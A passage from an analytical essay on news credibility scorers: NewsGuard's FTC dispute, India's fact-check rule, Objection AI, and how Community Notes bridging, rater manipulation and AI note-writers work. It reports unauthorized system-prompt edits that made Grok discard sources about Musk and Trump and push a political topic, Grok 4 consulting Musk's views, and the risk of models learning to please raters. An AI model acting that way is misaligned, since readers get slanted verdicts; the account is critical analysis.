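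Supporters of a single scorer can reply that it would have more money for defense than ten small ones. In the example, if the single scorer were ten times as hard to deceive as a small one, reaching all readers would cost $1 million under either arrangement, and reaching only 60% of them would cost more with the single scorer. If it were only three times as hard to deceive, $300,000 would reach all readers through the single scorer but only 30% of them through the ten small ones, assuming that a method that deceives one scorer doesn't work on the others.

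It is unclear whether extra money buys that much protection. Qazi and colleagues' filter and *GuardRAG* need no additional LLM calls, so small scorers could afford them too. Investigating campaigns costs more. OpenAI says it has teams that work to disrupt covert influence operations, and a small operator might struggle to match them. Small scorers could share what they learn about attacks, but if they all installed the same filter, an attacker who got past it once could get past it everywhere.

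The cost of an attack is also likely to fall. Şimşek (2026) argues in *Safeguarding Access to Reliable Information in the Age of AI* that generative AI makes persuasive falsehoods cheaper to produce while verification remains expensive. If the cost of an attack fell from $100,000 to $1,000, attacking ten scorers separately would cost only $10,000, and that cost would no longer deter a government. Having ten scorers would still help if some of the attacks failed.

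## Control by governments, owners and paying customers

Whoever sets a scorer's criteria can affect every verdict at once, without having to deceive the scorer as a propagandist does by planting evidence for each false story. For example, if NewsGuard passed all sites on its ownership criterion, each outlet that conceals its owners would gain 7.5 points without anyone reopening a review.

The reward for this kind of control, or capture, grows with a scorer's audience. If a softer criterion is worth $1 million a year to a company when the scorer reaches 1% of readers, it would be worth about $60 million at 60%, but there would still be only one operator to sue, buy or threaten. Small scorers can also attract pressure. NewsGuard's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which opened a lawsuit against the US government, puts the company's share of the market for tools that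 help advertisers avoid unsuitable sites at less than 0.1%.

### A government against a scorer

In November 2024 Andrew Ferguson, then a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US antitrust law, wrote on X that NewsGuard had led "collusive ad-boycotts" to censor conservative and independent media. President Trump made Ferguson the agency's chairman two months later. On May 20, 2025, the FTC sent NewsGuard a civil investigative demand, which is similar to a subpoena. It contained 31 requests, going back to NewsGuard's founding in 2018, that covered the company's ratings, methods, finances, customers and correspondence.

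The FTC was also reviewing a $13.5 billion merger between the advertising companies Omnicom and Interpublic (IPG). *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2025) described them as the third and fourth largest firms that buy advertising space for clients. In June the FTC proposed to allow the merger if the merged company agreed not to direct its clients' spending based on publishers' political or ideological viewpoints.

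Newsmax, a conservative broadcaster with a low NewsGuard score, objected that this wording would still let Omnicom use NewsGuard. The final order, of September 26, defined political viewpoints more broadly, to include views on "the veracity of news reporting" and on whether a publisher keeps to journalistic standards, which is almost exactly what NewsGuard rates. NewsGuard calls the order a blacklist. That is a little too strong, because the FTC lets Omnicom apply such ratings when an advertiser expressly asks for them. But an average automated campaign runs on 44,000 websites, and many advertisers probably accept their agency's defaults.

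NewsGuard handed over about 41,000 pages and met FTC staff ten times. NewsGuard's *Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand* (2026), filed in January, says that its legal costs had exceeded 28% of its revenue from advertising services. On February 6, 2026, NewsGuard sued the FTC, with lawyers from FIRE. The Commission itself rules on such petitions, and in March it rejected NewsGuard's in a decision written by Ferguson, whose motives the petition had questioned.

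In April the FTC and eight states sued three more advertising groups, Dentsu, WPP and Publicis, and settled with them at the same time on terms much like Omnicom's. The FTC then told the court that it no longer needed NewsGuard's records and withdrew its demand. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Drops Ad Boycott Data Demands Made to Media Matters, Others* (2026) reports that the agency withdrew similar demands to the Global Disinformation Index and Media Matters, a liberal media watchdog, the same week.

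NewsGuard still wanted an injunction, a court order that would stop the FTC from enforcing the merger condition or reviving the demand, but Judge Dabney Friedrich refused. The U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings* reports that, according to NewsGuard's lawyer, the judge refused because the company hadn't shown irreparable harm. The refusal therefore didn't settle whether the FTC had retaliated, and NewsGuard may ask again. The company appealed immediately. Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders* reports that at the hearing on October 6, the appeal judges questioned NewsGuard's lawyer about what harm the company had suffered. The court had apparently not ruled by early December.

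### Collusion or retaliation

The FTC's case is about competition between advertising agencies. The FTC alleges that from 2018 the largest agencies, which would normally compete by offering clients different standards, worked through two trade associations to set a common "Brand Safety Floor". Sites that fell below it, including those the agencies considered sources of misinformation, risked losing advertising from all of them at once. The FTC says that NewsGuard and the Global Disinformation Index used the misinformation category to cut off income to sites whose political views they disliked.

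If rival agencies did agree on a common list, that is a legitimate antitrust concern, and much of it would be familiar to critics of centralized scoring. But the agencies settled without a trial, so no court has tested the allegation. The orders also go further than preventing collusion requires, because they restrict what a single agency may do on its own if it thinks a publisher is unreliable, rather than only forbidding agencies to agree on standards with one another. Public Knowledge, an American technology policy group, objects in *The FTC's Consent Order in the Omnicom Ad Agency Merger* that the Omnicom order ignores more likely harms from combining two huge agencies.

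NewsGuard argues that the FTC punished it for its opinions. To prove retaliation under the First Amendment, it must show that its ratings are protected speech, that the FTC's actions would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that its speech caused those actions. Its evidence includes Ferguson's statements before and after he became chairman, the breadth of the demand, and the change to the merger order after Newsmax complained. It also quotes an April 2025 interview in which Ferguson said regulators can investigate a company and cost it a lot of money, so the easiest course is "Do what we say".

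Ferguson replied in *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand* that the demand was one of 17 still outstanding in the same investigation, and that recipients included agencies and trade associations that don't rate anything. NewsGuard had not changed what it published in the nine months since the demand. The merger order came after the demand and so couldn't have caused it. Ferguson also noted that several commenters had asked for stronger wording. NewsGuard says in its complaint that the only commenters who did so were Newsmax and groups it funds, but Ferguson's list includes the British broadcaster GB News.

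These are reasonable points, but they don't rule out retaliation. A genuine investigation can include one company for a bad reason, and a later order can be evidence of what the agency wanted all along, even though it can't have caused an earlier demand. NewsGuard's co-founder Gordon Crovitz told The Washington Times (2026) that the company has no contracts with the three agencies that settled in April. That makes its role in their alleged collusion harder to see, but it also makes it harder for NewsGuard to show that it lost existing business because of the settlement. However, the complaint describes one long-standing client that declined to renew after the Omnicom order, citing "recent developments".

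Media Matters fared better in a similar case. In August 2025 a judge blocked the FTC's demand to Media Matters and called it a straightforward First Amendment violation. The FTC appealed. Claims Journal's *FTC Close to Settlements in Ad Boycott Probe, Lawyer Says* (2026) reports that the FTC's lawyer told the appeal judges that Media Matters had partly harmed itself by challenging a demand that had been confidential until then. Judge Patricia Millett was skeptical that a target should have to stay silent to avoid blame for its own injury. The results may differ partly because Media Matters won its injunction while the demand was still in force, whereas the FTC had withdrawn its demand to NewsGuard before Friedrich ruled.

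Having more raters would not have protected NewsGuard from the merger condition. Ferguson stresses that the condition covers any organization offering similar ratings, so ten small raters would have lost the same customers that one large rater did. It would have helped more if each agency had visibly used a different rater with different criteria, because the FTC would then have had a weaker argument that they all followed one standard.

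FIRE (2026) warns that a government of either party could use the same powers against other news organizations. This pressure can affect ratings even if the scorer never loses in court. If legal costs take more than a quarter of the income from a line of business, an operator may soften its ratings of a politician's allies or stop rating them. Nothing suggests that NewsGuard did so, but if a less resolute scorer did, its readers would have no way of knowing.

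### The evidence that NewsGuard is biased

Conservative critics say that the FTC was responding to a real problem. The fullest recent version of their case is the Washington Free Beacon's *A Media Watchdog Is Helping To Train AI Models*, from a conservative news site. It compares NewsGuard's scores for Chinese state media with those for conservative American outlets:

| Outlet | NewsGuard score |
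|---|---|
| Washington Free Beacon | 80 |
| The Daily Wire | 49.5 |
| China Daily (Chinese state media) | 44.5 |
| China Global Television Network (Chinese state media) | 44.5 |
| One America News Network | 22.5 |
| Newsmax | 20 |
| The Federalist | 17.5 |

The site also counted 20 NewsGuard executives and advisers who donated to Democratic candidates between 2015 and 2022, and six who donated to Republicans. It says several studies found that left-leaning outlets score higher on average. It also cites a $750,000 Pentagon contract from 2021. The contract raises the opposite worry from the FTC case, that a scorer may become too friendly with a government that pays it.

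NewsGuard replies that the critics cherry-picked their examples. Fox News scores 20 points higher than the liberal MSNBC, and the conservative Daily Caller outscores the liberal Daily Kos. Complaints also come from the left. Consortium News, a left-leaning site with a low score, sued NewsGuard in 2023, and a court dismissed the case in 2025, ruling that the ratings were protected opinion.

Neither the averages nor the exceptions can show whether the scores are fair, because outlets on one side may publish more falsehoods. The donations show what NewsGuard's people believe, but not whether those beliefs affected the scores. The comparison with China Daily is more informative because it shows how much one pass-or-fail judgment can change a score. China Daily leads Newsmax by 24.5 points, and 22 of those come from the criterion on publishing false or egregiously misleading content, which China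 Daily passed and Newsmax failed. If both had failed it, China Daily would have scored 22.5 and Newsmax 20.

NewsGuard counts a claim as false only if clear evidence contradicts it, so a government that suppresses evidence can raise the scores of its own newspapers. Matt Skibinski, NewsGuard's chief operating officer, conceded to the Free Beacon that China's control over information may conceal some falsehoods, but argued that guessing would be worse. This is a serious flaw in comparisons between countries, but it doesn't depend on the analysts' politics. A better test of political bias would give analysts articles from American outlets with the names removed and see whether the passes and failures changed.

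The Free Beacon also found an apparent mistake in its own rating. NewsGuard had cited a Free Beacon article, about a voter registration group working with a medical software company, as an example of false content. When the Free Beacon produced web pages that supported the article, NewsGuard removed the example but didn't admit an error, and the score stayed at 80. Nobody outside the company could have found the apparent mistake if NewsGuard had published only the score. Its public criteria and explanations didn't prevent the dispute with the FTC, but they let critics argue about particular judgments as well as motives.

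The critics' fear that these scores will shape chatbots may be premature. Skibinski said that AI companies license only NewsGuard's data on Russian, Chinese and Iranian sources, not its ratings of American sites. Anthropic and Microsoft told the Free Beacon that they don't train models on NewsGuard's data.

### A government as the scorer

India's government tried to give legal force to its own fact-checks. In April 2023 it amended its internet rules to require platforms to make reasonable efforts not to host posts about "any business of the Central Government" that an official fact-check unit had identified as fake, false or misleading. A platform that ignored the unit risked losing its protection from liability for what users post. In March 2024 the government appointed the fact-checkers at its press office, the Press Information Bureau, as the official unit. India's Supreme Court suspended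 the appointment a day later, until the Bombay High Court could decide whether the rule was valid.

The comedian Kunal Kamra, the Editors Guild of India and others had challenged it there. In January 2024 two judges disagreed. Justice Gautam Patel thought the government would be judging claims about itself, and that platforms would delete posts rather than risk losing their protection. Justice Neela Gokhale would have upheld the rule, reading it as a limit on deliberate misinformation and not on criticism or satire. A third judge, Atul Chandurkar, sided with Patel in September 2024, and the court struck down the rule.

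Chandurkar's reasons would apply to many official scorers. India's constitution lists the grounds on which the state may restrict speech, such as public order and defamation, and falsehood alone isn't one of them. Citizens' right to speak doesn't give the state a duty to make sure they hear only the truth. The rule didn't define "fake", "false" or "misleading", so neither users nor platforms could tell what it covered. It also treated people unequally, because a newspaper could print a sentence about the government that a website might have to remove. The government had also made the rule under a law that didn't authorize it.

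India already had independent fact-checkers, including Alt News and BOOM. The problem was that the rule would have attached a legal penalty to the verdicts of only one fact-checker, the government's. Publishing its criteria would have helped clarify the vague wording, but the government would still have decided whether criticism of itself met them. Under the ruling, the Press Information Bureau can still publish fact-checks that call a post false, as anyone else can, but platforms don't face a legal penalty for disagreeing.

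Under a 2019 law in Singapore, any government minister can order a correction notice to appear with a statement that the minister considers false. The original statement can often stay up, so the notice is closer to a trust label than to deletion. Someone who objects must ask the same minister to reconsider before going to the High Court.

### An owner who can edit the instructions

Grok's owner can change its verdicts much faster than a legislature could. A chatbot works from a system prompt, which is a set of instructions that its operator writes and the model reads before each conversation. A sentence added to the prompt applies to every new answer. Three episodes in 2025 showed how this can go wrong on political subjects.

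In February, users found that Grok's prompt included an instruction to ignore all sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. They could find it because Grok would display its instructions on request. Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's founders, said that an employee had added the line without asking anyone, that Musk was not involved, and that xAI had removed it. This kind of change is especially damaging in a credibility scorer because it removes evidence before the model can evaluate it, so Grok could have cleared the two men even with sound reasoning.

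On May 14, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions, including some about baseball. Musk, who grew up in South Africa, had often posted on the subject. xAI said someone had changed Grok's prompt without authorization, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company promised to publish the prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, require review before any employee could change them, and have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock. It published the prompts but never publicly named the person who made the change.

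Publishing the prompt soon proved useful. In early July, people could read new instructions for Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints in the media were biased and not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated. On July 8, Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praised Hitler. xAI deleted posts and removed the line about political incorrectness. It later apologized and attributed the behavior to a different cause, an update to code that fed into the bot. According to xAI, the update had restored old instructions for 16 hours, including ones to match the tone of other users' posts and not to fear offending people. If that explanation is right, the published prompt did not include everything that shaped Grok's answers.

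An owner's views can also influence a model without any instruction. Soon after xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, users noticed that it sometimes searched for Elon Musk's posts before answering questions about subjects such as Israel and the Palestinians. Nothing in its prompt told it to consult Musk, so a customer could not have learned of this behavior by reading the prompt. xAI explained that the model, when asked for its opinion, had reasoned that it should look up what the company or Musk thought. The company then added an instruction to rely on independent analysis.

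xAI blamed the first two episodes on people who broke its rules, and there is no public proof that Musk ordered any of the changes. But Musk has also openly promised to change answers. In June 2025 Grok told a user that right-wing political violence in the United States had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016. Musk called this "objectively false", said that Grok was repeating the legacy media, and added that he was working on it. Such promises are hard to judge from outside. Nobody has shown how much of AI judges' harsher treatment of right-leaning sources is error, and an owner who believes that all of it is will see a political edit as a repair.

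Having several scorers would have helped more here than in the other cases. Perplexity's bot was answering questions on the same platform, and xAI's changes didn't affect it, so anyone who asked both bots could have noticed that only Grok kept mentioning South Africa. But few readers compare answers, and Grok has a button on every post. A change to Grok's prompt would not have affected another company's app built on xAI's model, but a change made through training would have.

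Publishing the rules also helped, although it didn't stop xAI from adding suspicious lines. In February and July, outsiders identified those lines within days, much faster than they could have inferred them from thousands of answers.

### Customers who pay for verdicts

Anyone who disliked a news story could buy a verdict on it from Objection AI. Aron D'Souza, a lawyer who helped organize the lawsuit that destroyed the news site Gawker, launched the company in April 2026 and called it a "natural extension" of that case. Peter Thiel, the billionaire who financed the lawsuit, is one of Objection's backers. The Intercept's *The Peter Thiel Ally Who Helped Kill Gawker Wanted to Save Journalism* (2026) describes how Objection worked.

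Objection charged customers $2,500 to $5,000 to file an objection against a published statement, with different prices on different pages of its website. Investigators then identified the factual claims, collected evidence and invited the journalist to reply. The company said that its investigators included award-winning journalists, former CIA and FBI agents and military intelligence officers. They ranked evidence by how close it was to the event, with court filings, emails and transaction records first and untraceable anonymous sources last. A panel of AI models judged the claim, and the result fed into an "Honor Index", a credibility score for the journalist. Objection also offered arbitration, which both sides would have to accept.

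D'Souza's argument begins with a real problem. People whom a newspaper describes falsely may be unable to afford a defamation suit, and only 28% of Americans told Gallup in 2025 that they trusted the media. D'Souza thinks a few rich families have too much influence over the press, and that journalists should publish the material behind their stories so others can check it, as scientists do. D'Souza also considers anonymous sources one of the greatest imbalances of power in the modern world, because the accused can't confront them.

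The Intercept replies that many newsrooms already publish data and code, and that the imbalance usually favors the company over the employee who exposes it. D'Souza also cites research by two University of Chicago scholars in which an AI judge followed precedent 99% of the time, compared with 61% for human judges. The scholars reject the idea that this makes AI the better judge. They argue that human judges sometimes depart from a rule to avoid a bad result, and that nobody understands how the models reach their decisions.

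One of Objection's cases concerned an article in The Mirror, a British newspaper, which reported that Amazon employees had been told to keep working around a dead colleague. The Mirror credited the claim to The Western Edge, an investigative outlet that had reported it first. Objection put the Mirror's reporter on trial, and its list of evidence included other articles that repeated the claim but not the Western Edge story. D'Souza said that repeating a claim is no defense in defamation law. That is broadly true, but a company that promises to rank evidence by closeness to the event should have started with the original reporting. The investigator was also anonymous. D'Souza said this prevented bribery and that the name would appear once the case ended.

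A panel of models can't correct such an omission if every model reads the same incomplete file. The customer also chooses which reporters are judged. Suppose the system wrongly rules against an accurate story 10% of the time, and its errors are independent. A company that objects to ten accurate stories by the same reporter would pay $25,000 at the lower fee and have a 65% chance of at least one verdict against that reporter. Another reporter who makes just as many mistakes but writes about school boards might never face an objection. An index built from these cases would partly measure the wealth and anger of the people and companies a reporter covers.

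In late May, shortly after D'Souza's interview with The Intercept, the company took down the platform. A notice said it was rebuilding after feedback, for "an epistemic and primary sourced future". D'Souza told The Intercept that customers had asked for more complex investigations and would pay much more for them. That would move the service further from ordinary people who can't afford a lawyer. In July, Here & Now's *Objection* (2026), a public radio segment, featured Gary Baum of The Hollywood Reporter, who had been baffled by an email saying that someone had filed an objection to his work.

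Competition could make this problem worse. If three services each had a 10% error rate and their errors were independent, a customer who submitted an accurate story to all three would have a 27% chance of getting at least one verdict against it. The customer could then advertise that verdict and not mention the others. Credit rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid for ratings of their own mortgage securities and could take their business to whichever agency gave the highest ratings.

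Rules about payment would limit paying customers' influence more than a larger choice of scorers would. If a service had to publish every objection, including those that failed, and name who paid for each, readers could see if a company had lost nine times before it won. The service could also exclude paid cases from the Honor Index and base the index on randomly chosen stories. Customers would still get an answer to their complaints, but they could no longer change a reporter's score by paying for one case after another.

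## Spreading the judgment over many raters or many scorers

On X, more than a million volunteers can write and rate Community Notes, short notes that add context to posts. A note appears under a post only if contributors who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Community Notes is the largest working example of bridging, and nobody can buy a verdict from it the way Objection's customers could.

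The system started in January 2021 as a pilot called Birdwatch, with a simpler rule that counted a note as valid if 84% of its raters found it helpful. In *The Making of Community Notes*, an interview with the team that built the system, Baxter, Coleman and colleagues say they wanted notes that people across the political spectrum would accept. They had also decided to publish the data and the code, and simple vote counts are easy to manipulate when everybody can see how they work.

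### How bridging works

Contributors rate a note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). The main algorithm then looks for the numbers that best predict all the ratings at once:

$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

Here $\hat{r}_{un}$ is the predicted rating of note $n$ by rater $u$, and $\mu$ is the overall mean. The term $i_u$ is the rater's tendency to be generous or harsh, and $i_n$ is the quality of the note. The last term is the product of the rater's viewpoint, $f_u$, and the note's viewpoint, $f_n$. The algorithm infers these viewpoints from who has agreed with whom in the past, without data on anyone's politics, although Li and Bakker note that in practice the viewpoints closely match left and right.

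The model predicts that raters will like notes that share their viewpoint, so their approval adds less to a note's quality score. According to *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026), X currently shows a note if its quality score $i_n$ is at least 0.40, its viewpoint score $f_n$ is between −0.5 and 0.5, and it passes some further checks.

Suppose the overall mean is 0.2 and no rater is unusually generous or harsh. Ninety raters have a viewpoint of 1 and ten have a viewpoint of −1. They rate two notes:

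| Note | Helpful in the camp of 90 | Helpful in the camp of 10 | Helpful overall | Quality $i_n$ | Viewpoint $f_n$ | Shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100% | 0% | 90% | 0.3 | 0.5 | No |
| Second | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.5 | 0 | Yes |

For the first note, the model has to predict 1 in one camp and 0 in the other, so $0.2 + i_n + f_n = 1$ and $0.2 + i_n - f_n = 0$. This gives the note a quality of 0.3 and a viewpoint of 0.5, so it fails both tests. The old 84% rule would have shown the first note and rejected the second.

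The real algorithm also pulls its estimates toward zero, and it pulls quality five times as hard as viewpoint. Laprevotte calculates that this has the same effect as starting each note with about nine ratings of zero. If $\bar{r}$ is the average amount by which a note's ratings exceed what the other terms predict, and $k$ is the number of ratings, then

$$i_n = \bar{r} \cdot \frac{k}{k + 8.97}$$

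The second note has an $\bar{r}$ of 0.5, so it would need 36 ratings to reach 0.40. A note that everyone found helpful would have an $\bar{r}$ of 0.8 and need only nine. Oddly, a favorable rating can lower a note's score. If a generous rater's expected rating is 0.7, a "helpful" rating exceeds it by only 0.3, which lowers the average of a note that has just reached the threshold.

New contributors can only rate notes at first. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) explains that they gain points when their rating matches a note's eventual status, lose points when it doesn't, and need five points to write notes. This keeps out careless raters, but it also rewards people for guessing what others will say. Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026) describe how a displayed note can lose its status and regain it as more ratings arrive. X locks the status two weeks after the note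 is written.

Meta has adopted X's algorithm for Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Meta's *Community Notes*, a help page updated in September 2026, says the feature has fully launched only in the United States and is being tested in 16 Latin American countries. A note on Meta's platforms doesn't reduce the post's reach.

### How much notes reduce sharing

Slaughter and colleagues (2025) estimated how posts with notes would have spread without them, and found that reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared. Laprevotte cites three studies with estimates between 45% and 62%. These findings support the claim by X's Keith Coleman that notes cut resharing by about half.

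But Laprevotte reports that notes have historically appeared after roughly 80% of a post's engagement has happened. If reposts follow the same pattern, cutting the remaining 20% by 46% prevents only about 9% of all reposts. An earlier study of the program's rollout on X also found only limited reductions in overall engagement with misinformation.

Estimates of the delay vary with the sample. ISD's *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025) gives a median of more than 15 hours between a misleading post and its note. During Hurricanes Helene and Milton, only 10% of the popular false claims ISD sampled received a visible note, and those notes took an average of 46 hours to appear, though people needed accurate information far sooner.

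### Posts without a note

Wack and Warren found that Grok usually answers hours before a note appears. They drew their posts from a 10% sample of the replies in which X users asked Grok to verify something in January and February 2026. Only 3.3% of the posts displayed a note, and Grok gave about thirty answers for every post with a note.

Notes appeared on 7.0% of the posts that Grok judged false and 1.6% of those it judged true. If each note prevented 9% of its post's reposts, notes would have prevented less than 1% of all reposts of the posts that Grok judged false. This estimate is rough because it assumes that all posts were equally popular and that Grok was right. Notes appeared somewhat more often on popular posts, so the true effect may be a little larger.

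Bobek and colleagues found a similar gap a year earlier, in a sample that included jokes and general questions as well as requests for verification. Of the posts that people had asked Grok about, 11.2% drew a request for a note, but only 4.9% received any note. Contributors wrote 8,018 notes on these posts, and raters found 18.8% of them helpful enough to display. Of the posts that users had specifically asked Grok to verify, only 2.2% displayed a note. For 85.7% of all posts that eventually displayed a note, somebody had asked Grok first.

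Grok is faster than Community Notes and covers far more posts, but its typical reply reaches only a few dozen people, while a note appears to everyone who sees the post. Bobek and colleagues suggested finding posts that need notes by looking at which ones users ask Grok about, and X now does this for the AI systems that write notes.

Community Notes can't help readers who doubt a true post, because X doesn't display the notes that contributors write to say a post is not misleading. Wack and Warren examined the scoring code from August 2026 and found that both rules that can promote a note to display apply only to notes that call a post misleading. X paused ratings of "not misleading" notes in March 2022, after raters often said that the posts didn't need a note. It later resumed the ratings, and its documentation says that it plans to display these notes.

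Contributors had written 2,981 of these confirming notes on 1,557 of the posts in Wack and Warren's sample, more than a quarter of the notes on those posts. Raters marked them "helpful" 60.6% of the time, compared with 50.0% for notes that called a post misleading. This doesn't prove the confirming notes would have passed the bridging test, since the support could have come mostly from one side. But X could easily find out by applying the same test to both kinds of notes.

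The rule matters because, according to Grok, about half of the posts people questioned were true. Someone who doubts a true post saying that the city halved its bus fares can get confirmation from Grok but not from a note. Professional fact-checkers also rarely confirm claims, as only 8% of the verdicts from 39 organizations in Wack and Warren's comparison were "true". X's current rule would not allow the "Verified" tag that solved the implied truth problem in Pennycook and colleagues' experiment.

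### Agreement and truth

A bridging algorithm measures agreement rather than accuracy, and people who usually disagree can still share a mistake. Still, the notes that pass seem to be accurate on at least one subject that researchers have checked, COVID-19 vaccines. Medical professionals judged 97% of the notes they examined entirely accurate, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a paper by the team that runs the program. Vaccines have an unusually large scientific literature, so notes about breaking news may be less reliable.

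The more common failure is probably a correct note that never appears. Baxter and colleagues reply that a note has limited use if it can't convince people on both sides, and that showing it could reduce trust in the whole system. They add that even bitter opponents often agree on specific facts, for example that a video shows a bombing from two years ago. A note under the bus-fare post could say that the annual report shows a 45% rise, not a doubling. Supporters and opponents of the fare cut might both accept this, though they would not agree on a note that called the policy a failure.

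This is a good reason to write narrow notes, but a weaker reason to hide a correct one, since a note that one camp rejects could still inform readers who belong to neither. The algorithm may also treat a lack of ratings from one side as disagreement. R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes* describes a filter that blocks notes whose early support comes mostly from one side, and points out that raters on the other side may not have seen the note.

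Many notes fail only because too few people rate them. Laprevotte examined 529,847 notes that had passed every main test except the quality threshold. About a third would have passed with more ratings of the same kind. But 44% of the older notes in this group received no ratings that counted after their first day.

### Coordinated raters

Anyone who dislikes a note can ask their followers to vote it down. The Columbia Journalism Review's *Get Noted* (2025) describes how Shadow of Ezra, a Telegram channel with more than 160,000 subscribers, did this after one of its posts on X received a note. The post claimed that Jacqueline Kennedy used "vitamin B" as a code for methamphetamine. The note became visible after about three hours, the channel asked subscribers to rate it unhelpful, and about a day later it was no longer displayed. The journalists found at least twenty similar appeals by this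 channel and another. Notes also stop being displayed without such appeals, so the timing suggests that the appeal worked but doesn't prove it.

Bridging makes it harder for one camp to promote its favorite notes, but it also gives each camp something close to a veto. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found in simulations that a coordinated minority could stop notes with a particular slant from appearing while leaving other notes unaffected. Laprevotte puts the necessary share at 5% to 20% of raters. Outsiders could at least notice such a campaign, since fewer notes with that slant would appear.

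A group willing to take its time could also fake agreement. Its members would first rate other notes so as to be classed on opposite sides, then all endorse the same bad note. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) tested this on past data in *Gaming Consensus* and found that fewer than ten ratings could push up to 10.7% of lower-quality notes over the threshold. Some of the researchers work at X, which has since added a defense that uses ratings from contributors it shows notes to at random. These raters are harder to recruit for a campaign because they don't choose which notes they see.

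Faster publication may make this kind of attack easier. Laprevotte proposes that X also publish a note if its ratings are at least as strong, on eight measures, as those of five notes already published. In a replay of 857,256 notes, this added 35,945 to the 91,670 that X had displayed. When randomly chosen raters judged the notes, 86% of ratings were favorable for the additions, compared with 91% for X's own selection. Under the proposal, a single established account could suppress 5.6% of targeted notes, down from 24.4%, but five accounts could promote 17.7%, up from 4.0%.

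The danger is greater where a government can organize the raters. In *Community Notes*, a March 2026 opinion on Meta's plans, the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, warned about coordinated disinformation networks and about expansion into repressive countries, some elections and conflicts. According to Tech Policy Press' *Oversight Board Flags Human Rights Risks in Meta's Global Community Notes Rollout*, the Board also doubted that notes were suitable as a platform's main tool against misinformation.

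### AI writers and human raters

Since September 2025, outside developers have been able to run AI systems that write Community Notes, while human contributors still rate the notes. This is meant to combine the speed of an automated scorer with a human decision about what readers see.

Li and Bakker, researchers at MIT, ran one of these systems for three months. It wrote 1,614 notes. They compared these with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts, using 108,169 ratings. Raters in the political center scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher than the human notes on a scale from 0 to 1. The advantage was nearly as large among left-leaning raters but only about 0.01 among right-leaning ones. Raters thought the AI notes had better sources and less biased language, but more often called them unnecessary, partly because the AI sometimes corrected jokes.

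Despite their better ratings, only 13% of the AI notes were displayed, compared with 18% of the human notes. AI systems could write about a post only after enough users had flagged it, so their notes usually came later and received fewer ratings. When Li and Bakker counted only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes did slightly better than the human notes.

R Street examined all the AI writers on X between September 2025 and March 2026 and found the opposite result for display rates, with 18.0% of AI notes appearing, compared with 8.9% of human ones. The two studies are compatible because R Street's human notes include many on obscure posts that few people see or rate, while AI systems write about posts that users have already flagged. R Street also found that AI notes took about as long as human ones to get a verdict (medians of 6.0 and 6.3 hours), so writing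 notes faster doesn't solve a shortage of raters.

X itself now runs the most productive AI writer, the Community Writer. Miller and colleagues report that it wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of all displayed notes in June 2026. It uses two versions of Grok, one specially trained on what contributors have found helpful. It checks early ratings every minute and deletes notes that seem likely to fail, so it takes up relatively little of the raters' time. AI writers helped raise the number of notes displayed per day by 86% in the year to September. Coverage may therefore be better now than Wack and Warren found for posts from early 2026.

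This brings back some of the central control that Community Notes was supposed to avoid. The eight AI contributors that Indicator counted in May are not necessarily eight separate operators, because the Community Writer uses several accounts. *Helpful Community Notes on X, by type of author*, Indicator's tracker, shows the AI share peaking at 58.8% on May 5, and X's own system accounted for 52% of displayed notes a month later. The dates and methods differ, but the figures suggest that one company wrote most of the AI notes.

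Raters can only judge notes that have been written. Among posts with a displayed note, 42% had no note by a human. If Grok misses a falsehood, X's users may get a wrong answer when they ask about it and see no note under the post. Even Li and Bakker's independent system used Grok to gather evidence and an OpenAI model to write the text, so two notes with different authors may share the same mistake.

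X also controls who can write notes and how many. A new AI writer has to pass an automated test of whether its notes address the claim without adding opinion. After that, its daily limit depends on its success with raters. A net success rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500. This discourages spam, but it also discourages notes on subjects where the two sides rarely agree. Training a model on past approval also discourages such notes, and may teach the model to please raters rather than to be right.

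X has limited its own power in some ways. The Community Writer uses the same public interface and has the same quotas as its competitors, and X has published its code and prompts. The published material would reveal an instruction to avoid notes about Elon Musk, for example. It might not reveal the same tendency if the model had learned it in training, since the specially trained version of Grok works from a short prompt. Researchers could still look for missing notes in the public data.

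X is also testing a closer form of cooperation, the "collaborative note", in which an AI drafts the text and human contributors rate it and help refine it. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) studies these notes. People can add what the AI couldn't find. The driver who knew about the broken ticket machines could point out the problem before the note appeared, although raters would still need some evidence.

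### Scorers that readers choose

Community Notes gives all readers the same verdict. Another way to spread power is to let each reader choose a scorer. Francis Fukuyama and colleagues proposed this in Stanford University's *Report of the Working Group on Platform Scale* (2020). They called it "middleware", software from independent companies that would sit between a large platform and its users. One service might only add labels such as "unverified" to news stories, while another might also decide how to rank posts. Fukuyama compared a dominant platform's power over public debate to a loaded gun left on a table, which somebody else may pick up even if its present owner can be trusted not to use it.

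Bluesky, a smaller rival to X, has built part of this. Since March 2024, it has let people and organizations run their own labelers, which are services that attach labels to posts or accounts. Users subscribe to the labelers they want and choose whether each kind of label should hide a post, add a warning or do nothing. For example, one independent service labels screenshots from other social networks. A labeler could also publish credibility scores, and a reader could subscribe to two of them and compare the results.

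Bluesky keeps some central control, because users of its official app can't turn off the company's moderation service. Other labelers affect only the users who subscribe to them, and most people leave default settings alone. If 95% of users never add a labeler, the company's labels are the only ones most people see.

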